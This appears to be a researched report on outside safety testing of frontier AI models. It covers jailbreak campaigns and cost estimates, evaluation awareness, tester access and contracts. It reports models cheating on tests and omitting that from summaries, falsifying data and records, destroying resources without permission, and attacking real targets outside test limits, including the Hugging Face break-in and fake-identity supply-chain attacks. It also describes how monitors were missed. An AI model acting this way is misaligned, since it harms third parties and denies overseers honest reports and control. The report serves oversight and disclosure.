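OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 much more intensively. It spent over 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which is about 80 years of work for a single chip. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also describes attacks by four private firms and by UK AISI:

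| Tester | Access | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search | Not fully described | Over 700,000 GPU-hours | Best jailbreak solved 10.0% of cyber tasks, then 0% after fixes |
| Four private firms | Monitor's reasoning and live classifier decisions | More than a month, from 3 June | Number of findings not given; OpenAI addressed all of them before launch |
| UK AISI | The same, plus the exact wording of OpenAI's policies | Several rounds | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |

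OpenAI tested its best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities. With blocking on, the jailbreak let an attacker solve 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, and the figure fell to 0%.

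That 0% applies to one attack, not to UK AISI's jailbreaks, some of which worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. They also appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. OpenAI does not say how many rounds there were, what UK AISI found in each, or whether the later jailbreaks took longer than the earlier ones. OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks by launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

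The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI's safeguards because UK AISI could see which classifier had flagged a message and why, which a criminal would have to guess. But the four firms could see similar information, and OpenAI's automated search had a very large budget. The most likely explanation is that UK AISI's specialists tried methods that the search did not cover.

One of OpenAI's own tests had already shown signs of a weakness in cybersecurity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases it should have flagged but only 80.6% of the cyber ones.

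The earlier system card, which OpenAI published for the limited preview of GPT-5.6, was more reassuring. Its safeguards section described the automated search and the fall to 0%, but included no results from outside jailbreak testers. The private firms had started work on 3 June, though it is unclear whether UK AISI had already found its jailbreaks when the preview began.

### Is it getting harder to break safeguards?

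Expert time is a useful measure of a safeguard's strength because it is part of what an attack requires. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and over seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. The first jailbreak used a publicly known vulnerability, while the second required a new technique.

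This is good evidence that at least one developer had built much stronger safeguards, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. UK AISI doesn't name the systems, so the difference may reflect different priorities at two companies rather than progress over time. Blocking the one public technique might also have raised the first figure from minutes to hours without any deeper improvement.

Protection was also uneven across systems and subjects. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested, and basic ones still worked on some recent systems. Testers could often get harmful answers much more easily on subjects other than biology, even from the same model. More capable models did not resist attacks much better. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI concluded that a safeguard's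 strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it.

Later tests do not show whether the trend behind the 40-fold figure has continued or reversed. UK AISI took six hours to break GPT-5.5 and often only hours to break GPT-5.6, but those jailbreaks were for cyber attacks. Many cyber requests have legitimate uses, so developers cannot block them as freely as requests about biological weapons. With Fable 5, UK AISI got answers to single questions within hours but had found no universal jailbreak by its release. The tests also differed in how much access and help the developer gave. To measure the trend, UK AISI would have to attack successive models in the same domain and under the same conditions.

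Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as attacks become more automated. UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking, for example, automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A specialist might spend weeks building such a tool but need little time to use it on the next model.

Models with downloadable weights are a separate problem because anyone can retrain them to stop refusing harmful requests, and their developers can't fix copies that people already have. One possible safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found that filtering effectively removed dangerous abilities while leaving others intact, but that further training might undo the protection.

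### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four developers' safeguards by estimating the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the researchers broke known jailbreaks into their building blocks and wrote software that recombined these into new attacks. They then sent the models several hundred thousand prompts on subjects including chemical, biological and cyber attacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it met the leaderboard's 75% cut-off.

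| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $24 for cyber attacks; $58 for an attack that worked in every domain |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

To see how such estimates can work, suppose each attack costs $2 to test and one in 29 is a universal jailbreak. Someone trying attacks at random will spend $58 on average to find one. If 21,000 attacks all fail, the 3/n rule puts the share that work below about one in 7,000, so the average cost would be at least $14,000. The figure for the strongest models is therefore a minimum that depends on how much testing FAR.AI did, and it is little help in judging which of the two is better protected.

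The estimates also assume an attacker who uses FAR.AI's software without much skill. For some models, improvements by experts increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Experts at UK AISI, for example, repeatedly found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, where FAR.AI found none. At an assumed $200 an hour, $14,000 would pay for 70 hours of a specialist's time, and UK AISI often needed only a few hours. However, UK AISI had information that ordinary attackers lack, and FAR.AI published its comparison after OpenAI had worked on blocking the reported jailbreaks.

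The comparison is most convincing about the models ranked weakest. All four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions, and small errors in the cost estimates are unlikely to explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. Some of the successful jailbreaks against the weaker models used pieces that a person could find online in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI points out that an attacker who fails with one model can try another, so the least protected model matters a great deal to everyone's security.

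That argument depends on how much help the weaker model can give, which the estimates don't measure. A $24 jailbreak is less worrying if it only produces malware that attackers can already download. The estimates also leave out how many legitimate requests each model blocks.

FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, with defences that other developers already use. Google is less optimistic, since it considers fixing jailbreaks long-term work. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol support FAR.AI's view on known techniques, and a developer whose model is vulnerable to them could copy much of the protection. The results don't show that anyone can reliably stop new techniques.

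### Cheating on the test

Outside testers also look at what models do when nobody is trying to misuse them. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete on its own, measured by how long the task would take a person. OpenAI reports that METR detected an unusually high rate of cheating, with the model exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbade. METR therefore did not consider the time horizon a robust measure of the model's abilities.

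Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 70% if the tester counts cheating as success, 40% if cheating counts as failure, and 57% if the tester excludes the three cheating attempts. A common version of the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Eight-hour tasks would therefore be within this model's time horizon if cheating is counted as success or excluded, but beyond it if cheating is counted as failure. The choice of rule affects the result more when a model cheats more often.

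OpenAI suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated because training had made it more persistent and better at following instructions. OpenAI's own tests had found that the model went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case, the model couldn't find three virtual machines a user had allowed it to delete, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. METR's finding was consistent with a problem OpenAI already knew about, but it also showed that the problem could spoil a capability measurement.

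UK AISI's results were less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in the cyber tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. In one impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service, which triggered a security alert at UK AISI. In a separate test with impossible goals, it sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid checks it expected, a change that a count of cheating attempts alone would have missed. It also often left its cheating out of its summary to the user, even when it had called the method cheating in its private reasoning.

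### Attacks that nobody requested

At the end of July 2026, UK AISI discovered that models had attacked real targets during one of its cyber tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do. On 28 July, its monitoring system detected data leaving the test environment through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

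Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that UK AISI had run the test 122 times with several models and found problems in ten of the runs. It counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most notable case, an agent used social engineering to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. The counts alone don't show how much more likely one model was to misbehave than the other, because that also depends on how many runs each model had.

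The institute disclosed the incident on 4 August, when another testing organisation also disclosed attacks by OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). UK AISI described changes to its test security on 1 October, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued the supply-chain attack.

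UK AISI also built a safer way to look for this behaviour before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of every tool, so Astra could not reach a real network. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results:

| Instructions about internet access | Runs with this behaviour | Share |
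|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 12.0% |
| More explicitly forbidden | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |

In these simulations, Astra wrote malicious contributions to open-source projects that were not part of the challenge. It created fake identities to deceive the projects' developers, and sometimes made useful contributions first to win their trust. Astra often asked the user for permission, but in 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Clear instructions reduced the behaviour about 30-fold but did not eliminate it, and people will sometimes forget to forbid something that seems obviously wrong.

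UK AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is surprising because Astra stayed within its limits much better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI planted a tempting shortcut in the infrastructure around very hard hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it 55.4% of the time at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

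Both findings can be right. OpenAI's training may have taught Astra to leave test infrastructure alone, but not outside projects. Astra may also be better at carrying out a long supply-chain attack that an older model would have abandoned or botched. A developer that tested only with the planted shortcut would have recorded no failures and missed the other behaviour.

It is less certain that Astra would attack a real project. The model often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions but was running further experiments to find out. If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much less worrying. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

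On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its alignment results that finding no failures in a test does not establish reliability elsewhere. It doesn't attribute the warning to UK AISI's work or report any new training in response to the simulations.

### New flaws, confirmations and open cases

The value of an outside test depends partly on whether it told the developer anything new. For the tests described so far, the public record supports these judgements:

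| Test | What the developer had reported | What changed | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | Nothing about these flaws | Fixed within one business day | Missed flaws |
| UK AISI on biological safeguards | Other extensive stress tests | Fixes to the product, enforcement and classifiers | Missed flaws |
| UK AISI on GPT-5.5 | Targeted red teaming | Safeguards updated, final version unchecked | Missed flaw; success of the fix unknown |
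| UK AISI on GPT-5.6 | Best automated jailbreak down to 0% | Work on blocking specific jailbreaks; more expected | Missed flaws |
| FAR.AI on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | No comparable cost estimate | No fix announced with the results | Unclear whether the developers knew |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | More overreach than in GPT-5.5 | METR did not rely on the time horizon | Confirmation, with a new consequence |
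| UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra | Better respect for limits than GPT-5.6 Sol | Follow-up experiments | Behaviour that OpenAI's main tests missed |

It is partly an inference that OpenAI's own staff missed the weaknesses that UK AISI and CAISI reported. OpenAI never says that its staff had not seen a particular weakness, and it says it expects any model to have some universal jailbreaks. But it would have had little reason to leave a known flaw in place until an outside tester reported it.

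Outside tests of capability are mostly consistent with OpenAI's ratings, including its decision not to rate GPT-5.6 Sol Critical for cyber capability. According to OpenAI, Irregular, a security company, gave the model 197 challenges to find and exploit new flaws in current software and hardware. The model solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. UK AISI tested it in a simulated company network, where it completed a 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small organisations with weak defences once inside their networks. This capability is dangerous but well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

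OpenAI's own test of Astra produced more alarming results than the outside test by Irregular, which saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had Astra attack a widely used browser, with access to the source code, the web and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI rated Astra Critical. A company that relied only on Irregular's test might have rated it too low, so a developer with more computing power and better tools can sometimes find more than an outside tester.

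Outside testers also confirmed that Astra's safeguards were stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but they found a smaller improvement than OpenAI did. In OpenAI's test of planted instructions, about 3.8% of attempts succeeded against Sol and 0.2% against Astra. Over 15 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 44% for Sol and 3% for Astra. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, used 1,810 attacks from its own contests and estimated that the success rate over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. OpenAI's result probably overstates Astra's resistance, because OpenAI had trained Astra against GPT-Red, the automated attacker used in the test. Gray Swan's attacks were a better test of how Astra handles unfamiliar methods.

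A similar difference appeared in biology. Astra gave safe responses to 99.8% of the severe requests in OpenAI's test, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2%. Astra accepted 95.3% of the harmless requests in SecureBio's test, down from 99%. OpenAI and SecureBio agree that Astra refuses more, but they used different questions and evidently had different standards for what a model should refuse.

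Some outside results are described in too little detail to classify. Four private firms attacked Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required both forbidden help and little loss of the model's ability. But in its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. Its staff may have succeeded because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI doesn't give the order of events, so it may also have fixed those weaknesses before the firms looked for them. The system card includes no jailbreak test by UK AISI, which had broken GPT-5.6 in every round.

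Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested Astra for three days and found that it falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. At the highest reasoning setting, however, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in about half the samples. OpenAI claims that Astra is better aligned, but Apollo did not think the low rates were substantial evidence either way.

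## What limits what outside testers can find?

Access, time and equipment limit which failures outside testers can find. When UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6, for example, it could read OpenAI's policies and see the classifiers' decisions. Most testers get less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides access into what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it.

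### What each level of access shows

A tester who has only the public product sees what customers see, with every safeguard on. That can be enough to find a serious flaw, such as the one US CAISI demonstrated in the released ChatGPT Agent. But sending thousands of requests by hand is hard.

With API access, testers can use a program to send prompts and can build a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and prompts and manages its work. UK AISI built one for GPT-5.5 that kept a jailbreak working through long agentic tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that testers using simpler prompting could have missed how severe such an attack becomes. Participants in Fable 5's public bounty had no API access, so they could not have built a similar harness.

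Safeguards can hide what a model would do if they failed. In a cyber exercise without classifiers, Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic later found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the attack. A tester with only the protected version would have seen a refusal and would not have learned whether the model would harm strangers without those classifiers.

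A model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer, can reveal that the answer is misleading. UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that had begun earlier in a task. When Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, continued the sabotage, its reasoning and its output disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Someone who read only the output could have mistaken the work for honest research.

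A model's written reasoning can also mislead. During the PyPI attack, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found weak signs that it was sometimes less certain than it claimed. Monitors that read only the reasoning would have missed the attack, because they concluded from it that the model's actions had no real consequences.

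Even complete access to a finished model doesn't show how it came to misbehave, but the developer's training records may. After one serious incident, OpenAI found in its records that cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had increased during a training run. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, to have the developer retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

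A tester can have one kind of access without another. For example, outside reviewers of that incident read more than a thousand reasoning transcripts but could not send the main model any questions.

Deeper access carries risks for the developer. Testers might leak trade secrets, work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to words, or misuse a version that refuses no requests. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. They acknowledge that some tools for examining a model without exposing it are still too inefficient for large-scale use.

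### Short tests and changing versions

Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Irregular, which tests models for several developers, typically has 48 to 72 hours, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In that time it runs thousands of simulations or more across several models.

A few thousand simulations are too few to find rare failures reliably. Irregular found that models had attacked real targets in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a tester who ran 3,000 simulations would have a 26% chance of seeing at least one attack (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26). Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30,000 simulations. The attacks also tended to come hundreds of turns into a simulation, so a tester who stopped each simulation early to save time would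 probably have seen none.

A low limit on tokens, the units of text a model processes, can also make a model look less capable than it is. When UK AISI raised the limit in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

Testers may also examine a different version from the one released, because developers often continue training a model after testers receive it and change its safeguards until the last moment. UK AISI, for example, never managed to check GPT-5.5's final safeguards. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research compared GPT-5.6 Sol with pre-release versions and earlier models. Such comparisons can show whether a result holds from one version to the next, but a tester with only a few days may not have time for them.

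### What OpenAI asks testers to disclose

OpenAI's guidance, published on 29 May 2026, asks testers to state what claim a test is meant to support. A test might estimate the most a model can do, measure how well its safeguards resist attack, or compare several models. For a comparison, testers should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To find the limit of one model's ability, they should use the best setup they can, even if it suits no other model. OpenAI asks for these details in every report on agentic tasks:

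| Detail | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness condensed earlier work to keep it available |
| Budget, including attempts, time and cost | UK AISI's tenfold increase in tokens improved performance by up to 59% |
| Methods for drawing out the behaviour | UK AISI's harness carried a jailbreak through long tasks |
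| Checks that the result is valid | METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about six after it excluded cheating |

OpenAI also suggests reporting the cost of each successful attack, since an attack that rarely works may still be worth repeating if each attempt is cheap.

OpenAI's guidance would make reports much easier to interpret, but it has gaps. It allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, and its list doesn't include a record of what the developer withheld from the tester. It also leaves open how to test for misalignment. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.6 fell short of the guidance by omitting the number of rounds in UK AISI's jailbreak testing.

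### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do worse on a test of dangerous abilities.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that the Muse Spark model said it suspected it was being tested in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% of samples from internal ones. Apollo Research tested the model for behaviors including sabotage, covert actions and deliberate underperformance, and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed in any model.

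Muse Spark may have recognised the public benchmarks because its training data included their questions or similar ones. Meta's internal tests may also have looked more like ordinary use. We can't tell from the two percentages which explanation is right. They also count only suspicion that the model put into words, so a rate of 2.0% means it may still have suspected a test in some of the other 98% of cases. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to get better at concealing their awareness, and gives this as a reason to let testers access model internals. Meta has since released Muse Spark 1.1, which may behave differently.

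A good result is hard to interpret when the model suspects a test. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove the tested ability or block its release. The model still answered correctly, showing little sign that it would underperform on purpose. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of the samples with this incentive, compared with none when Apollo removed it. GPT-5.5 may have answered correctly because it was honest or because it recognised that its honesty was being tested.

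Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes how models behave. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models took more covert harmful actions when this awareness was removed and fewer when it was added. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half the samples, testers will measure a rate of 5.5%. If the next version suspects a test in 90% of samples, they will measure 1.9% and may report an improvement, although the model would behave just as badly in real use.

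More realistic tests should help, but a capable agent can look for clues that it is being tested. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, despite measures to prevent this. Models can also mistake a real environment for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did with the internet. When Anthropic reran parts of the PyPI attack with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous.

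### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known accident in AI testing began inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training runs in May and June for research models that the company never planned to release. The agents in these runs worked on isolated virtual computers and could get software from an internal package server. On 12 May, one agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file. Two weeks later, another agent used the server to reach the internet.

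An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. But when heavy use by agents brought the server down on 4 July, the leaders who handled the failure didn't know about the notes or understand their significance. Staff rebuilt the server, removed exposed credentials and resumed cyber testing.

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. By 8 July, agents that were stuck had built a new message board on the server. They shared ways of cheating, found Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and broke into the company's servers on 11 July. They obtained some private data and credentials for other systems.

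Most of the agents already had the answers by then. They kept going because they believed the grader would check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, when agents were breaking into one of its research clusters. The company connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

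OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that customers' models have, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It monitored the models' reasoning during many training runs, but not during this test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company made its monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

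### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together they sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

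The reviewers also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI's first announcement described models trying to steal test solutions, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, although every case the reviewers found was a small, obvious trial.

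The reviewers' findings depended heavily on how much time and data they had. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on its premises, and they began with about 285 transcripts. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied far more data. The reviewers spent six days there in total and substantially revised their findings after each return visit.

OpenAI set the reviewers' dates and agreed their seven questions in advance. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the company's fixes would work. OpenAI had cut off access to the main model after the incident, so nobody could test whether it would do something worse in other circumstances. The transcripts were too long for the three reviewers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. That model made mistakes and tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and about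 5% of the agents involved had been instances of it. The reviewers could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Accidents at two outside testers

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in outside tests, one at Irregular and one at UK AISI that included Mythos 5's attempted supply-chain attack. UK AISI's run counts for each model allow a rough comparison. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because some agents left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

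UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them what else they could do with it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led an agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The institute's general security monitoring took three days to catch the activity. By then, a human volunteer had refused the malicious code.

At Irregular, the internet access was accidental. Its engineers made up a company name for a simulated target without noticing that it matched a real domain. The models had been told they had no internet access, so when they reached the real site, they treated it as part of the exercise and broke in. Irregular thinks this reveals little about the models, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could have done the same.

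Anthropic takes a less comforting view of similar incidents in tests built by an unnamed partner. It first called them closer to operational failures, but now considers its models' behaviour reckless. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, assumed without checking that it was allowed to attack, and deleted some of the company's records. Both views can be right, because a properly isolated test would have prevented the damage without making the model more careful.

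Anthropic's own initial search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three such incidents. While gathering material for an investigation by METR, Anthropic discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, and found a fourth incident there. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. Anthropic had no warning of misbehaviour this serious from its routine tests before release.

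### The new precautions

OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they have tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company also promised to review how it and outside testers agree on internet access, reduced safeguards and stopping rules.

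UK AISI now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access, and is adding live monitoring that can block actions. It also checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. Irregular plans to recheck invented names before each test, since somebody may register a matching domain after the test is written. Anthropic has set requirements that partners must meet before running its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

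These measures address the known causes, but some could make tests less informative. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. A model may also find it easier to recognise a heavily restricted environment as a test. Monitoring is difficult too, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to behave suspiciously. Irregular says existing tools flag most of the permitted attacks as well as the forbidden ones.

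### Too few testers, too late

Stricter precautions will also make testing more expensive, and some evaluators already struggle to afford it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and often share one connection with a strict usage limit. One company wanted to build a harder cyber test from unpublished software flaws, but a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits during its six days at OpenAI, which provided them for free. The reviewers also needed OpenAI to raise their usage limit tenfold.

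The need for secure places to work also limits outside testers. The most revealing material is often too sensitive to leave the developer's premises, so testers need supervised access there, which the developer's security staff have to arrange. Anthropic's agreement with METR is more generous than OpenAI's was. It lasts eight weeks, can be extended, and lets METR see transcripts from outside the incident period. But few organisations could spare experts for that long, and demand is growing. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators.

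Some testers want to start testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence for this. OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved, so outside testing before release would not have covered it. The warning signs also appeared in training, two months before the attack.

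Testing earlier also has drawbacks. Developers train many more models than they release, so the same few testers would have less time for each. Results from an early version may be out of date within weeks. Since the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test, an outside tester with weaker security could cause the kind of accident that early testing is supposed to prevent. It would make sense to reserve early outside tests for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, and to check first that the test environment is isolated.

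Developers can also try to increase the number of testers. In July 2026, Microsoft announced its External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes the alliance's unrestricted gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and its separate network of specialists who can join Microsoft's red-team operations. Microsoft wants people who know languages, cultures and technical fields that its own team doesn't cover.

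The gifts are small. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support*), and a group at New York University received the same amount (NYU, 2026). If all 18 laboratories received that much, the total would be $450,000, slightly more than METR's computing credits for six days. With $25,000, a laboratory could pay native speakers to test a public chatbot in a language Microsoft has neglected, but it could not buy even one of the software flaws that a difficult cyber test might need.

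## How independent are outside testers, and what does the law require?

An outside tester with enough time, money and access may still depend on the developer in other ways. The developer may have picked the tester, or may be able to hold back the report. Five questions make independence easier to judge: who chooses the tester and the tests, who pays, who controls access, who approves publication, and who must act on the result. Individual agreements vary, but these are the usual answers:

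| Question | Hired firm | Non-profit evaluator | Government institute | Uninvited researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tester and the tests? | The developer chooses the firm and agrees the tests with it | The developer invites the evaluator, which often designs its own tests | The government chooses the tester, and the institute designs the tests | The researcher |
| Who pays? | The developer | Often donors, with computing from the developer | Taxpayers | The researcher, an employer or a grant |
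| Who controls access? | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer, before release | The developer, which can ban an account |
| Who approves publication? | The developer | The evaluator, but the developer can hold back non-public information | The institute, within its agreement with the developer | Nobody, unless the researcher has signed terms |
| Who must act on the result? | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, unless the government uses a separate legal power | Nobody |

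Dependence on the developer in one respect can undo the benefit of independence in the others, so counting the favourable answers in a column would not give a useful score. For example, an evaluator who designs every test and publishes the full findings will still miss a great deal if the developer provides only a heavily protected version of the model.

The last row is the weakest for all four. Developers often act on what testers tell them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the company's work with US CAISI and UK AISI with concrete improvements to its systems, but OpenAI made those improvements by choice. When the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, it used export controls, which have no fixed connection to any test result.

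Some non-profit evaluators have negotiated terms that give developers only partial control over what is published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer. The developers then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, but METR wrote the public report and controlled its conclusions. METR also designed the exercise to recur at intervals instead of before each release, so testers are under less pressure from launch dates.

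### What OpenAI's contracts allow

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outsiders who test its models before release. It calls the excerpts illustrative, so a particular tester's contract may differ.

One excerpt lets the tester, called the "supplier", use the work non-commercially for research and academic publication. The tester must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission, and must submit the text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

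The agreement defines confidential information broadly, including the tester's own work, the terms of the agreement, and anything produced by a model that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. It also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model. Testers often get an earlier version than the public does, so the clause, read literally, could keep their results confidential even after the launch. A tester whose report OpenAI rejected might also need permission to explain which clause had blocked it.

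Under another, less restrictive excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers can publish non-commercial results without approval if they come from a generally available version. A researcher who was blocked from publishing a result could therefore repeat the test on the public product. That wouldn't help if the finding came from a version without safeguards. Two years is also a long wait in this field, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after about three months.

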